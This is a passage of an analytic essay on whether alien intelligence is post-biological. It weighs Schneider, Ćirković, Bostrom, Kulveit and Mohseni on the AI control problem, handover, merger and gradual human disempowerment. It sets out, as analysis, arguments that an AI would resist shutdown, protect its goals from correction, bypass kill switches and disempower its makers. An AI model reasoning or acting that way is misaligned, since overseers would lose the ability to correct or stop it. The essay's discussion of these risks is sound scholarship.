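Cirkovic (2018), in *Post-postbiological evolution?*, calls it a common assumption that technology will soon "entirely substitute" for the biological processes underlying human life. He asks what might come after that, and argues that in many scenarios the products of culture would eventually merge with nature and become indistinguishable from it. Nobody could then tell through a telescope whether the makers had kept control, or whether there had been any makers. His book *The Great Silence*, published the same year, is meant to make readers take Fermi's paradox more seriously, according to Wright (2018) in *Milan M. Ćirković*, a review of the book.

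Ćirković finally confronts the fear of AI in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), an essay on two books critical of transhumanism, the view that people can and should improve the human condition through technology. He insists that no future is possible without managing existential risks, and his realistic examples include supervolcanoes, engineered pandemics and runaway climate change, but not AI. He says that many people take "AI is the next step in evolution" to mean "AI will exterminate us", and calls this "unsupported nonsense", citing Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

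He argues that new forms of life don't have to wipe out the old ones. Bacteria did not die out when more complex cells evolved, and birds and lizards still flourish alongside mammals. This is a real objection to anyone who treats a successor as a replacement, as Shostak does. It's less reassuring about humans in particular. Bacteria and birds are huge groups with many ways of living, whereas humanity is one species, and its closest relatives, such as the Neanderthals, are all extinct. Bacteria also survived without keeping control of anything. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI the goals its makers intend. Their argument doesn't rely on a general law of evolution, so examples from the fossil record don't answer it.

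Ćirković also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who holds that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants" and that fighting them would be an evolutionary mistake. But AIs won't carry our genes, so to be our descendants they must inherit something else, such as our values. Ćirković thinks they could. He writes that even a world without humans need not be a "world without our values", and that which future we get depends partly on our decisions. This comes close to stating the alignment problem, though he offers it as comfort. In 2008, however, he had expected post-biological civilizations to lose most of their biological motives, including the protection of infants.

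## Schneider: the control problem as a danger in contact

Of the main writers on post-biological extraterrestrials, Susan Schneider is the one who names the control problem and gives reasons to think it might have no solution. Her *Superintelligent AI and the Postbiological Cosmos Approach* (2017) cites both Yudkowsky's chapter on the dangers of AI and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Ćirković co-edited the book that contained Yudkowsky's chapter, but he left those dangers out of his own SETI papers.

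Schneider came to the subject from the philosophy of mind. She said in UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders ‘Alien Minds’ for NASA* (2015) that NASA invited her to speak about alien minds after reading her newspaper essay about uploading the brain, and that she hadn't thought about alien minds before. Bostrom's book was new at the time. Schneider pointed out that Shostak, Dick and the physicist Paul Davies had all argued for post-biological aliens without discussing superintelligence.

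### A short window and a broad definition

Schneider starts from what she calls the short window observation. As Gizmodo explains it, a society able to send radio signals is probably close to upgrading its own biology. Shostak's timescale argument relies on a similarly short interval.

Shostak and Schneider describe different outcomes at the end of the window. A thinking machine might escape the control of the society that built it, a risk that does not arise when a society improves its own brains. Schneider told UConn Today that older civilizations had probably gone beyond human intelligence "through altering their biological natures", if they had survived technological maturity. Her broad definition of "post-biological" covers this case, so she could be right about post-biological aliens even if no species ever lost control of an AI.

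According to the blog Conscious Entities, Schneider's 2015 chapter "Alien Minds" allows two ways for silicon to replace flesh. Either robots take over, or people gradually turn themselves into something very like robots. The blog also questions whether progress is normal, since ancient Egypt and China were stable for very long periods, and there may be many comfortable alien civilizations that never discovered electricity. But SETI looks for societies that have radio, and the short window opens only once they have it.

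The broad definition becomes a problem when Schneider moves from "postbiological" life to the danger of "an extraterrestrial AI". An enhanced species might well be dangerous to us, but the control problem wouldn't be the reason, because it concerns the relationship between an AI and its builders.

### Guessing what an alien AI wants

Schneider thinks many alien AIs will be biologically inspired superintelligent aliens, or BISAs, whose designers worked from the brains of a living species. According to the blog Conscious Entities, she expects that anyone who knew how the original species' brain worked would have some insight into how a BISA thinks. It would probably recognise an object from any angle and combine thoughts much as a language combines words. It might also have a "global workspace", which makes information from one part of a mind available to the rest. The blog argues that some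 of this is too obvious to be informative, because a superintelligence without these abilities wouldn't be very bright.

These conclusions describe how a BISA thinks, but we can infer little from them about what it wants. In a 2016 talk in Louisville, Schneider suggested that BISAs might share some aims with living things, such as survival, reproduction and, she hoped, cooperation.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes three ways to predict a superintelligence's goals. If its designers were competent, it will have the goals they meant to give it. If it is a close copy of a brain, it may inherit that brain's motives. And whatever it ultimately wants, some aims will help it get there. His list of these aims is the part most useful to someone who knows nothing about the makers:

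| Aim | Why almost any agent would have it | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | It can pursue its goals later only if it still exists | Software that can copy itself need not protect any one body |
| Keeping its present final goals | A future self with different goals would stop pursuing them | An agent sometimes has reason to change them |
| Greater intelligence | It makes better decisions | Intelligence has costs, and good advice may be enough |
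| Better technology | It gets more out of the same materials | The cost of developing it may exceed the benefit |
| More resources | Matter and energy serve almost any goal | Rivals may already hold everything within reach |

Schneider's hope for cooperation depends on the machine inheriting biological motives, which is doubtful unless it closely copies a brain. She compares the first superintelligences to deep learning systems, which engineers modelled only roughly on the brain. That resemblance is no reason to think such systems want children. Bostrom thinks an AI's motives could be much less human-like than a biological alien's, because evolution would have made the alien care about things like food, injury and offspring. Uploading or later enhancement could also corrupt the goals of even a faithful copy.

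Evolved creatures and Bostrom's agent would both try to survive, but for different reasons. An evolved creature usually values survival for its own sake. Bostrom's agent would try to survive in order to achieve its goal, and might destroy itself if that served the goal better. It would also cooperate only while cooperation helped it achieve that goal.

The idea of BISAs is also in some tension with the control problem. Schneider writes in her Nautilus essay that there may be no way to predict or control a superintelligence's goals. But if we can infer an alien AI's final goals from its makers, their influence on it must have lasted, and they must have achieved some degree of alignment, either on purpose or by copying themselves. Schneider partly allows for this when she says that a self-improving AI could quickly become unrecognizable unless it chose to limit its own redesign. Bostrom's list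 still applies to an unrecognizable AI, but it offers little reassurance.

### Why control might fail

In the Nautilus essay, Schneider gives three reasons why makers might be unable to control a superintelligence:

- Moral principles are difficult to specify in a foolproof way.
- A superintelligence could rewrite any principles that its makers had programmed into it.
- It could bypass safeguards such as kill switches.

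Schneider and Mandik (2018), in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, attribute the same reasons to Bostrom and write of the control problem that "perhaps it is even insurmountable". They add that moral philosophers don't agree on which principles are correct. But this disagreement is among human philosophers, and another species might have settled its ethics long ago.

The difficulty of specifying principles probably applies to other species too, because any brief instruction leaves out cases that its author didn't foresee. Schneider borrows Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses human cells to make them. She told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that an AI might interpret our goals in "perversely literal ways". It could do the same with an order to obey, so asking for obedience instead of morality wouldn't necessarily avoid the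 difficulty.

The claim about rewriting is only that a superintelligence could change its goals, and Bostrom's list gives it a reason not to. Suppose a machine's final goal is for its makers to flourish. It can foresee that a later version without this goal would neglect them, which would be bad by its present standards. So it has a reason to keep the goal and protect it from accidents, and greater intelligence should make it better at both.

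Schneider's worry still applies when the principles aren't part of the machine's goals. The mining system described earlier has the goal of extracting ore. If its makers add a rule against draining their reservoirs, the rule interferes with that goal, so the machine has a reason to remove it.

Bostrom also allows that an agent might change its final goals in four situations. It might want to win the trust of partners who can inspect its goals, or others might have preferences about what its goals are. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might save storage by discarding a goal that will almost never affect what it does. An interstellar probe that never expects to meet its makers again, for example, could discard the goal of protecting them.

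According to a commentary on Bostrom's book, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), an agent would probably only pretend to change its goals to please its partners, and would keep the old ones in reserve. The commentary adds that if final goals did change so easily, Bostrom's case for danger would be weaker, because it seems to assume stable and overwhelming goals. Schneider's argument has a similar problem, because if an AI's goals are easy to change, its bad principles, like its good ones, may not last.

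An AI's principles could also change by accident. In an interview with Naff in *Mind & Self in the Transhumanist Age*, Schneider said there was no guarantee that a system wouldn't override its ethical constraints as it evolved. An AI with a reason to preserve its goals might still be unable to do so, and an early machine might be bad at predicting how a redesign would affect it.

Goal preservation makes the difficulty of specifying principles more serious, because a machine with a slightly wrong goal has as much reason to protect it from correction as a machine with the right one. If its makers haven't solved the alignment problem before the machine becomes powerful, they might never have a second chance. If they get the goal right, goal preservation might keep them safe for a very long time.

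Schneider's point about safeguards is easier to defend. A machine with the goal of making paperclips has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it couldn't make them once it was off. By definition, a superintelligence also outthinks humans in every field, including the design of safeguards. But it might outthink any individual maker without outthinking an entire civilization, especially one with many slightly weaker AIs watching it. We don't know how much smarter than those AIs it could be before they could no longer guard against it.

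Schneider told Horgan that the first general AIs would probably be "savant systems", far better than people at some things and deficient in others. She thinks these could be harder to live with than a superintelligence if they lacked moral judgement. Control might therefore fail earlier than Bostrom expected. Schneider doesn't mention a consequence for SETI, which is that a savant system might destroy its makers and then be unable to maintain itself, leaving the planet with no civilization of any kind.

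### "Suppose I am right"

Schneider uses none of these reasons to argue that aliens are post-biological. In the Nautilus essay, she compares hardware instead. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas transistors switch billions of times. An AI can also run in many places at once, keep backups and survive a journey between the stars. "There is simply no contest", she concludes. This is a good case that machines would be better thinkers and travellers than we are, but machines could have all these advantages and still be under their makers' control.

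She then writes "Suppose I am right" and asks what follows if intelligent life out there is post-biological. She introduces the control problem only after this, when the makers' fate is already part of the supposition.

Schneider could have used the control problem earlier, to argue that species who build clever machines lose control of them. That would follow if no species could control a superintelligence. She would still need to say what the machines do next, since makers who have lost control may go on living. But she doesn't claim that control is impossible. She says that many people worry it is, and that some of the finest minds in computer science will "hopefully create safe systems". This supports a prediction that some civilizations, perhaps many, lose control, but not that "most" do.

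### The case against calling out

Schneider uses the control problem to argue against Active SETI, which means deliberately transmitting to other civilizations as well as listening for them. Frank Drake and Carl Sagan did this in 1974, using the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message to a star cluster. Schneider told UConn Today that Shostak wanted to transmit the entire Internet. She thought this was a bad idea even if there was only a 1 percent chance that a superintelligence could be harmful.

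Her argument needs very few dangerous AIs. She writes that "even one hostile civilization among millions could be catastrophic". Suppose that a million civilizations receive our signal and that each has, independently, a one in a million chance of being both hostile and able to reach us. The chance that at least one of them is both is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^{6}}\approx 0.63.$$

Even if nearly every civilization had solved the alignment problem, calling out to them would still be a terrible gamble. This may be why Schneider doesn't need to show that loss of control is typical, since a small probability of it is enough to justify a warning. The claim that most civilizations are post-biological needs a large probability, and the same evidence can't support both.

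The control problem isn't quite the right reason for Schneider's warning, though. Schneider described it to UConn Today as the problem of creating AI that will work to ensure the survival of humanity. If an alien species solved its own version, its AI would ensure that species' survival, and might be very dangerous to us if the species were hostile. An AI that had escaped its makers might not be hostile to us. We would not be the AI's makers in either case, so the danger to us would depend on its goals and its power. Schneider's case for caution works just as well if it rests on the fact that nobody knows what is out there.

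She expects most superintelligences to take no interest in us. "Would you really cross the universe to interact with an ant?" she asked in the same interview. But their indifference would not protect us. Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives a powerful agent some use for more resources. Once it can build self-reproducing probes, a single successful launch could begin the colonization of much of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet might do this to build better defences around the planet.

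This weakens the case against signalling. An AI that spreads in every direction will reach us whether or not we signal. Silence protects us only from one that stays far away but would act against us if it knew we existed, perhaps to eliminate a possible future rival. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, counts an extraterrestrial AI among the existential risks to humanity in a "Dark Forest" universe, where civilizations hide because others may destroy any that reveals itself. Bostrom says that nobody fully understands how superintelligences would behave if they suspected that others existed.

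Supporters of Active SETI point out that our radio and radar signals are already leaking into space. Schneider replies in the Nautilus essay that these signals are weak and soon blend into the galaxy's natural noise. Supporters could also say that we might be unable to recognise a vastly superior intelligence, so we should let it find us and design a way to communicate. She accepts this as a reason for signalling but thinks the danger outweighs it. For all we know, she writes, malicious superintelligences infect other planets' AI systems with viruses, and wise civilizations build cloaking devices.

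Schneider advises waiting until humans reach their own singularity, the point at which technology advances beyond our ability to predict it. Our superintelligent AIs can then tell us about "the prospects for galactic AI safety". Waiting a century would make little difference if the conversation would take centuries anyway. But the advice assumes that humans will still be asking the questions after the singularity, and that the AIs will answer honestly. This is close to Good's hope for a machine docile enough to explain how to control it. The advice also treats a superintelligence as tool AI that answers its makers' questions, although the essay is about a universe where machines have taken over from biology.

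### "A firmer grip on AI safety"

Later in the Nautilus essay, Schneider considers whether humans should avoid using advanced AI to explore space. She thinks a ban would be premature, because she expects us to have passed a tipping point by the time we can send out our own AIs. Either AI will have escaped our control, in which case humans won't be starting any space projects, or we will have achieved "a firmer grip on AI safety".

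She applies this only to humans, but there seems to be no reason it shouldn't apply to other species. If so, some spacefaring AIs escaped their makers and started their own space projects, while others belong to makers who gained firmer control over them before leaving home. Those makers have superintelligent machines, have survived the most dangerous period, and may last as long as anyone. Their civilization wouldn't have become artificial. Schneider doesn't estimate how often makers keep control. If she thinks humans have a real chance of doing so, she should presumably allow that other species have done it, perhaps often.

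Schneider could reply that control over AI might last until the first probes leave but fail a million years later. She could also say that makers with excellent control might use it to enhance their own minds, which would make them post-biological by her broad definition. Or she could say that "AI safety" might mean that the machines are benevolent rather than still obedient.

The either/or is probably also too simple, since a society could keep firm control of every individual machine and still lose its influence through competition, as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

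Times Higher Education's review of Schneider's 2019 book *Artificial You* complains that the discussion of alien AI distracts from the more immediate need to understand the dangers of AI on Earth. The passage about a firmer grip suggests that the two subjects are closer than the reviewer thought. Schneider's only evidence about other civilizations' chances of controlling AI is what she believes about ours.

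### Makers who would refuse to merge

The makers of AI might hope to avoid the control problem by becoming the machines themselves. Schneider has written more about this option than about any other, and she doubts that anyone would survive the change.

Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from *Artificial You*, uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to question whether a person survives a mind transfer. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. The scan succeeds and the android believes that it is Jake, but Jake is still lying in the scanner with his tumour. If having Jake's mental pattern were enough to be Jake, there would be two of him, and Schneider thinks only one person can be Jake. She calls this the reduplication problem. One remedy is to require that a person also follow a continuous path through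 space and time. Jake does, since he walks out of the laboratory, but the android doesn't.

Gradual replacement seems to pass this test, because the brain stays where it is while chips take over its functions one at a time. But Schneider worries that chips may be unable to support consciousness, in which case each one could remove part of the patient's experience. She also worries that the self may depend on a working brain, so that replacing too much of it would kill the patient, an effect she calls "brain drain" in her interview with Horgan.

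Schneider and Mandik describe a precautionary policy of not enhancing until someone has confirmed that consciousness survives. A species that followed it would refuse to merge at first, but might lift the ban if patients with small implants reported no loss of experience. Schneider proposes roughly this trial for humans. She also worries that a conscious being with a new brain might be somebody else. She told Horgan that these issues are "germane" to how intelligent life evolves throughout the universe, but she doesn't conclude that some species would refuse to merge.

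Refusal might not last. Schneider and Mandik find it hard to imagine mainstream society resisting better health, greater intelligence and a far longer life. Mandik also argues that the "metaphysically daring", who bet that they will survive uploading, may be fitter in the Darwinian sense, because they can make many more copies of themselves as digital backups. They would have this advantage even if they were wrong about surviving. Suppose one person in a thousand uploads, the number of uploads doubles every year, and the rest of the population stays the same. The uploads would equal the others in number after about ten years and outnumber them by about a thousand to one after twenty. If Schneider is right about copies, all the original uploaders would be dead by then, and the merger would have become competitive displacement.

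Mandik explains how the cautious could become a tiny minority, but not why they would disappear. They might also notice the copying and limit it, because at the start they would greatly outnumber the uploads and presumably own most of the computers.

Some people who shared Schneider's doubts might go ahead anyway, knowing that they would be handing over to a successor rather than merging with AI. She told Horgan that she might try brain chips if she had a month to live. After hundreds of years as herself, she might even long for a change and enhance, knowing that it could end her existence and leave a "descendant". She writes in the book that someone who believes there is no self might want a superintelligent "successor" because it would add intelligence to the universe.

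Schneider told Horgan that for the time being she would stick to slow, biological enhancements. A species that made the same choice could therefore become post-biological by her definition without merging with machines.

### Whether AI should succeed its makers

Schneider thinks that if machines replace their makers, it matters a great deal whether the machines are conscious. In "Alien Minds", she argued that superintelligent aliens would probably be conscious. By her 2016 Nautilus essay, she had come to think that a self-improving superintelligence might get rid of consciousness for efficiency, because people need conscious attention mostly for what is new to them, and very little would be new to a superintelligence. But if a machine valued its own experience, goal preservation would give it a reason to stay conscious, even if that made it slower.

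Schneider also suggests that a conscious AI might value us because it recognised the capacity for experience in us, as we recognise it in chimpanzees. A machine without experience would lack this basis for valuing us. Her example doesn't show that consciousness makes anyone kind, since people are conscious and have still treated chimpanzees quite badly.

In January 2026 the podcast The Trajectory (2026) released a long interview with Schneider in its series Worthy Successor. The host, Daniel Faggella, says the series is about which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". His description assumes that something other than humanity will be steering. The episode, *Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not*, is closer to Schneider's usual concerns. Its topics include why we shouldn't equate life with consciousness, how a fluent chatbot can perform the concept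 of consciousness without being conscious, and what a "global brain" might mean for ethics and governance.

She made a similar point about chatbots in an interview with Burnett. She said that what they write isn't evidence that they are conscious, and that consciousness might require a particular physical substrate, so researchers need to run many tests. On this view, a civilization that chose its successors by talking to them could easily hand its planet to machines that felt nothing. To choose a worthy successor, it would need to run the tests while it still had control and could change its mind.

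Schneider still holds that the most intelligent alien life is likely to be superintelligent AI, and she recently completed a three-year project with NASA on the subject. She is less fatalistic about humans. The description of *Artificial You* on her website calls it inevitable that AI will take intelligence in new directions, but says that "it is up to us to carve out a sensible path forward." Presumably aliens had a choice too, and some may have decided they didn't want a successor.

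## Whether building smarter machines leads to being replaced

A few species that refuse a successor would hardly affect the claim that most intelligence is artificial. They matter much more to the claim that nearly every old civilization has lost its makers, which Dick needs for his estimate that only one civilization in a million is biological. Each route from clever machines to absent makers needs its own premise to get that far:

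| Route | What would have to be true of nearly all civilizations |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Control fails, and the machines then remove their makers or push them aside |
| Handover | The makers choose to give up power, and don't live on under the machines |
| Merger | The makers choose to become machines, and nobody stays behind |
| Competitive displacement | Competition leaves no holdouts |

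Different civilizations could take different routes, so none of these premises has to hold everywhere. But nearly every civilization has to take one of the four routes, so the argument holds only if almost no species keep their machines as tools.

### When control fails

MacGowan and Ordway asserted in 1966 that highly intelligent machines must dominate their makers, and Schneider argues only that controlling them may be impossible. *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* makes a fuller case, though only about Earth. It concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and it rests on four premises:

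1. It is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by then.
2. If it is possible, incentives and coordination problems will lead someone to build it.
3. Aligning AI with its designers' goals appears to be hard, and many actors might build powerful AI, so some of it will be misaligned.
4. Disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals.

The first premise is easier to accept for older civilizations, which have had more time. The fourth probably applies to other species too, because it is about what helps a machine reach its goals. The second and third depend partly on many rival developers each fearing that another will build smarter machines first. A species with a single government, or one that finds it easy to keep agreements, might build its machines slowly and test each one for a century.

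Four premises can each be fairly likely without all four holding in nearly all civilizations. As an illustration, if each held in 90 percent of civilizations, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 66 percent. For all four to hold in 99 percent, each would have to hold in about 99.75 percent. The claim that something will probably happen to us is therefore much weaker than the claim that it happens to nearly all civilizations.

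Powerful machines would not necessarily leave their makers powerless. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks whether this would disempower humans. Power here roughly means things, such as money or technology, that help many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of aims. The amount of money and technology is not fixed, so machines could become enormously powerful while their makers also grew richer. But land and sunlight are limited, so machines could acquire all of them only by taking them from others.

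*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. For example, a society might be unable to correct its machines but still decide who governs it and what happens to its forests. If that's possible, most species that build AI could survive even if nearly all of them fail to control it.

### Choosing to step aside

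The makers might also give up power on purpose. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author calls very rough notes, contains a good argument for doing so. The argument is that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could be much better in all these respects. Refusing to hand power over to it might be "a grave mistake", rather like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions.

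This argument could persuade other species as well as ours, but it only supports handing control to an aligned AI. Such an AI would presumably keep its makers alive and well, unless they had asked it not to. The makers would disappear only if they misjudged the machine or wanted no descendants except machines. The first depends on how often alignment fails, and there's no obvious reason why nearly every species would want the second.

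Some evidence suggests that humans would not agree on a handover. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. The signatories included five Nobel laureates and public figures from both the left and the right. They are a tiny part of humanity, and they didn't rule out superintelligence forever, but they asked for machines that people can control, which is the opposite of a handover.

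However, a handover doesn't need everyone's agreement. A government or company that controlled the most powerful machines could give them authority over everyone else, for whom it would feel much like losing control. This makes the premise easier to satisfy, because only a few members of each species have to choose a handover.

Merger requires far more agreement, because individuals have to decide whether to become machines. Some would refuse because they doubted, like Schneider, that they would survive the procedure, or because they liked having bodies. If 999 of every 1,000 people on Earth merged, the remaining eight million or so would still roughly equal the human population before farming. They could survive for a very long time if the merged majority left them alone. That would depend on what the majority wanted and whether the two groups competed, so merger alone can't leave a planet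 without its biological makers.

A society that merged completely with machines might still control its AI. Its members would have new bodies and faster minds, but they could keep using other machines as tools. In that case, the civilization would be post-biological without anyone having lost power.

### Displacement without rebellion

The argument about competition is the most developed of the four, because Kulveit and colleagues devoted a whole paper to it. The paper covers economies, states and culture, all of which they think will stop depending on people. Ideas that stopped people from working, or killed them, used to weaken the groups that held them. But if machines did the work and produced the culture, such ideas could keep spreading.

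One reply is that the economy, culture and the state can each protect people when another fails. The state can regulate the economy, for instance, and culture can influence the state. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* compares this reply to a shell game. Each example sounds reasonable by itself, but all three systems are coming to rely less on people at the same time. Relying on one system to correct another puts more strain on the one that is supposed to keep people in power.

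Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns a similar worry into a bargaining model. People and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI doesn't care about people but may need their labour and institutions, so it may be willing to pay for them. Without any ability on the human side to impose costs on the AI, both parties can be better off than they would be without each other only if

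$$\theta < 1-\max(\bar{x},\,x_h).$$

Here θ is the AI's productivity without human help, as a fraction of its full productivity. x̄ is the share of resources that keeps human labour and institutions going, and *x*<sub>h</sub> is the share that leaves people as well off as they were before AI. An AI that gives people a share *x* can use the remaining 1 − *x* at full productivity. If it gives them nothing, it keeps all the resources but works at only a fraction θ of full productivity. It therefore gains from sharing only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ.

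Suppose AI lets people produce ten times as much from the same resources. In Mohseni's model, people then need only a tenth of the resources to live as well as before. If a tenth is also enough to sustain their labour and institutions, the arrangement can work until the AI can do 90 percent as well without people. After that, people need some other leverage over it.

People might threaten to harm the AI, but a given amount of damage matters less to an AI that produces more. Once people have neither kind of leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. If the AI also has insatiable goals, its alignment must get closer to perfect as it becomes more capable. Mohseni concludes that mutual dependence cannot replace alignment.

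Nothing in this algebra is specific to humans, so it applies to other species more easily than an argument about wages and taxes. But Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it grows more capable, and acknowledges that this isn't a result of the model. Also, the benchmark is the makers' standard of living before AI, and a species can fall well below that and still survive.

### Owners, diplomats and rebels

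*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues against Kulveit and colleagues that the most convincing versions of their scenario either rely on misaligned AI or leave power with a small number of humans. People will stop earning wages, but some will still own companies and land, and their AIs can invest the income for them. Competition may force an owner to stop supervising the machines, but it gives the owner no reason to let them keep the profits. Even if AIs earned wages, governments could tax them heavily.

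The notes also point out that a few dozen people lead the most important states and AI companies. If these leaders had aligned AI, truthful assistants could warn them that they were about to lose everything, and they would be few enough to make a deal. Gradual change would give them time to respond. The notes include a guess that everyone being disempowered even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

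For most people, rule by a few dozen owners might be nearly as bad as rule by machines. But the difference matters a great deal to the post-biological argument, because members of the biological species would still be in charge. If competition usually ended this way, the galaxy might contain many planets where a few members of the species that built the machines had kept control.

Formal ownership may not preserve control for long. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects British taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. The owners of an AI economy could similarly remain its legal owners while the machines made all the decisions. To keep control, they would at least need to understand those decisions well enough to notice that something was wrong, and trust one another enough to fix it.

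In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors isn't certain that coordination would fail, and says the crux is whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. The example is a group of small states in an arms race, each with its own superhuman diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first, while the less sophisticated ones reject any complicated settlement for fear of a trap. Nobody knows which is more likely for humans, and the answer could be different for a species that is better or worse at trusting strangers.

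*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of the resistance to AI. The feedback loops they describe all make the problem worse, and they assume that AI-enhanced security forces will hold off any revolution. Yet English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. As AI spreads, the people whose livelihoods depend on it may form one political bloc and the people it has displaced another. AI is also likely to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China, because their laws and institutions differ.

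The machine-breakers didn't stop the machines, so resistance alone isn't a good reason to expect holdouts. The uneven spread of AI may be a better reason. If three regions of one planet can respond so differently, it's hard to be confident that millions of unrelated species would all reach the same outcome. But a region that holds back can still lose to one that doesn't.

Falling behind economically doesn't necessarily mean disappearing, though. The Amish in the United States farm with horses, and their neighbours with tractors haven't displaced them. But the Amish survive partly because the law protects their property, and Kulveit and colleagues think this protection might fail once states no longer need people. We therefore can't infer from the Amish that holdouts would survive among powerful machines.

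Competition between civilizations could also eliminate the species that kept control of their machines, however many there were, if another species' uncontrolled machines spread through the galaxy and took every planet. This is the easiest way for a galaxy to end up without biological makers, because it takes only one failure. But humans are still here, so it hasn't happened to Earth yet.

### What a few holdouts do to the estimate

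Dick's estimate of one in a million comes from comparing a thousand biological years with a billion years in all. Suppose civilizations have been appearing at a steady rate for long enough that some have reached the end of that billion-year lifetime. Now let a fraction *q* of them keep control for as long as they exist, and let these last *T* years. The share of civilizations that are biological at any time is

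$$\frac{1{,}000\,(1-q)+qT}{10^{9}\,(1-q)+qT}.$$

Dick doesn't do this calculation, and the values in the table are illustrative, since nobody has evidence about *q* or *T*.

| Civilizations that keep control | How long these last | Biological share at any time |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 million years | About 1 in 90,000 |
| 1% | 1 billion years | About 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 1 million years | 1 in 1,000 |
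| 50% | 1 billion years | About 1 in 2 |

Dick's figure is very sensitive to exceptions. If species that keep control of their machines last as long as other civilizations, one such species in a million is enough to double the biological share. The claim that most civilizations are post-biological is much more robust, because it holds even if half of all species keep control, provided those species last only a million years.

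A defender of Dick could argue that biological species are short-lived compared with machines, which tolerate vacuum and radiation better and can repair themselves. But makers who keep control of their machines can use them to deflect comets and build new habitats, so it isn't clear why the makers would die out much sooner than the machines would on their own.

### A small risk for a billion years

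Dick's best reply is probably that nobody keeps control for a billion years. Even a small yearly chance of losing it permanently adds up over that time, and so does the chance that a ban on intelligent machines lapses.

For even 1 percent of civilizations to keep control for a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed on Earth, *p* can be no higher than about one in 220 million. These civilizations would have to avoid every fatal programming error, coup and careless experiment in that time. Losing control would have to be about 700 times rarer than the impacts that Dick thinks could bring down civilization.

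Mohseni argues that the danger might persist if some variants of an AI keep more resources for themselves and can therefore spread faster. Alignment would then last only while misaligned variants were reliably penalized, whether because monitors caught them, developers retired them or customers left them. Solving the alignment problem once wouldn't be enough, because somebody would have to keep penalizing misaligned variants for as long as new variants appeared.

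This is a strong argument against permanent control, but it doesn't fully support Dick's figure. If the risk of losing control is a constant *p* per year, control lasts 1/*p* years on average. If *p* is one in a million, almost every civilization loses control long before the billion years are up, but only after a million years on average. About one civilization in a thousand is then biological at any time, which is a thousand times Dick's estimate. The long timescales therefore support the claim that "most" civilizations are post-biological, but Dick's figure of one in a million also requires control to fail quickly, typically within about a thousand years.

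The reply also assumes that the risk never falls to zero, or at least doesn't fall toward zero quickly. Suppose the chance of losing control is 50 percent in the first century after a species builds superintelligent machines, and halves in every century after that. About 29 percent of species would then never lose control. If the chance started at 50 percent but fell more slowly, to one in three in the second century, one in four in the third and so on, only about one species in ten million would still have control after a billion years.

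The risk could fall quickly. A species might learn how to make its machines' goals stable, and each reliable machine could then help to check the next. The first few centuries, when nobody has much experience, may be by far the most dangerous. But each new kind of machine brings new risks, and a species that has been safe for a million years may stop being careful. If the species spread to many planets, control would be more likely to fail on at least one of them but less likely to fail on all of them, unless machines from one planet could attack the others.

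If machines had a one in a million chance each year of destroying themselves or breaking down, practically none would last a billion years either. Dick's argument requires that chance to fall almost to zero. Anyone who expects machines to become that safe should explain why makers with the same technology couldn't make loss of control equally rare.

A species that loses control to an aligned AI may survive for as long as the AI does. The species dies out only if alignment also fails or if a disaster that the AI can't prevent kills it.

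### The only example

Estimates of how often makers lose control all come from thinking about one planet. Charbonneau argues that SETI scientists have long projected the fears and hopes of their own society onto extraterrestrials. During the Cold War, they wondered whether civilizations usually destroyed themselves soon after inventing radio. At Byurakan, the astronomer James Elliot proposed combining the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals in one explosion far from Earth, so that aliens might detect the X-rays. In 2022, when people were worried about the environment, speakers at a symposium discussed looking for industrial pollution in the atmospheres of other planets. Scientists who are anxious about AI now predict that they will find it in space.

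People also project their hopes onto extraterrestrials. Frank Drake, who devised the Drake equation, fully expected an alien civilization to give us vast libraries of useful information. Charbonneau describes the projection of fears by saying that "existential fear had turned into existential forecast".

An idea with an embarrassing origin can still be true. People who feared nuclear war were right that it could end a civilization, and people who fear AI may be right too. Charbonneau's thesis also doesn't fit the history perfectly, since Dick and Shostak were predicting machine aliens well before the recent alarm about chatbots and so weren't simply following the news. But if Charbonneau is right, the agreement among so many SETI writers shouldn't impress us much, because they were thinking about the same planet and often reading the same forecasters.

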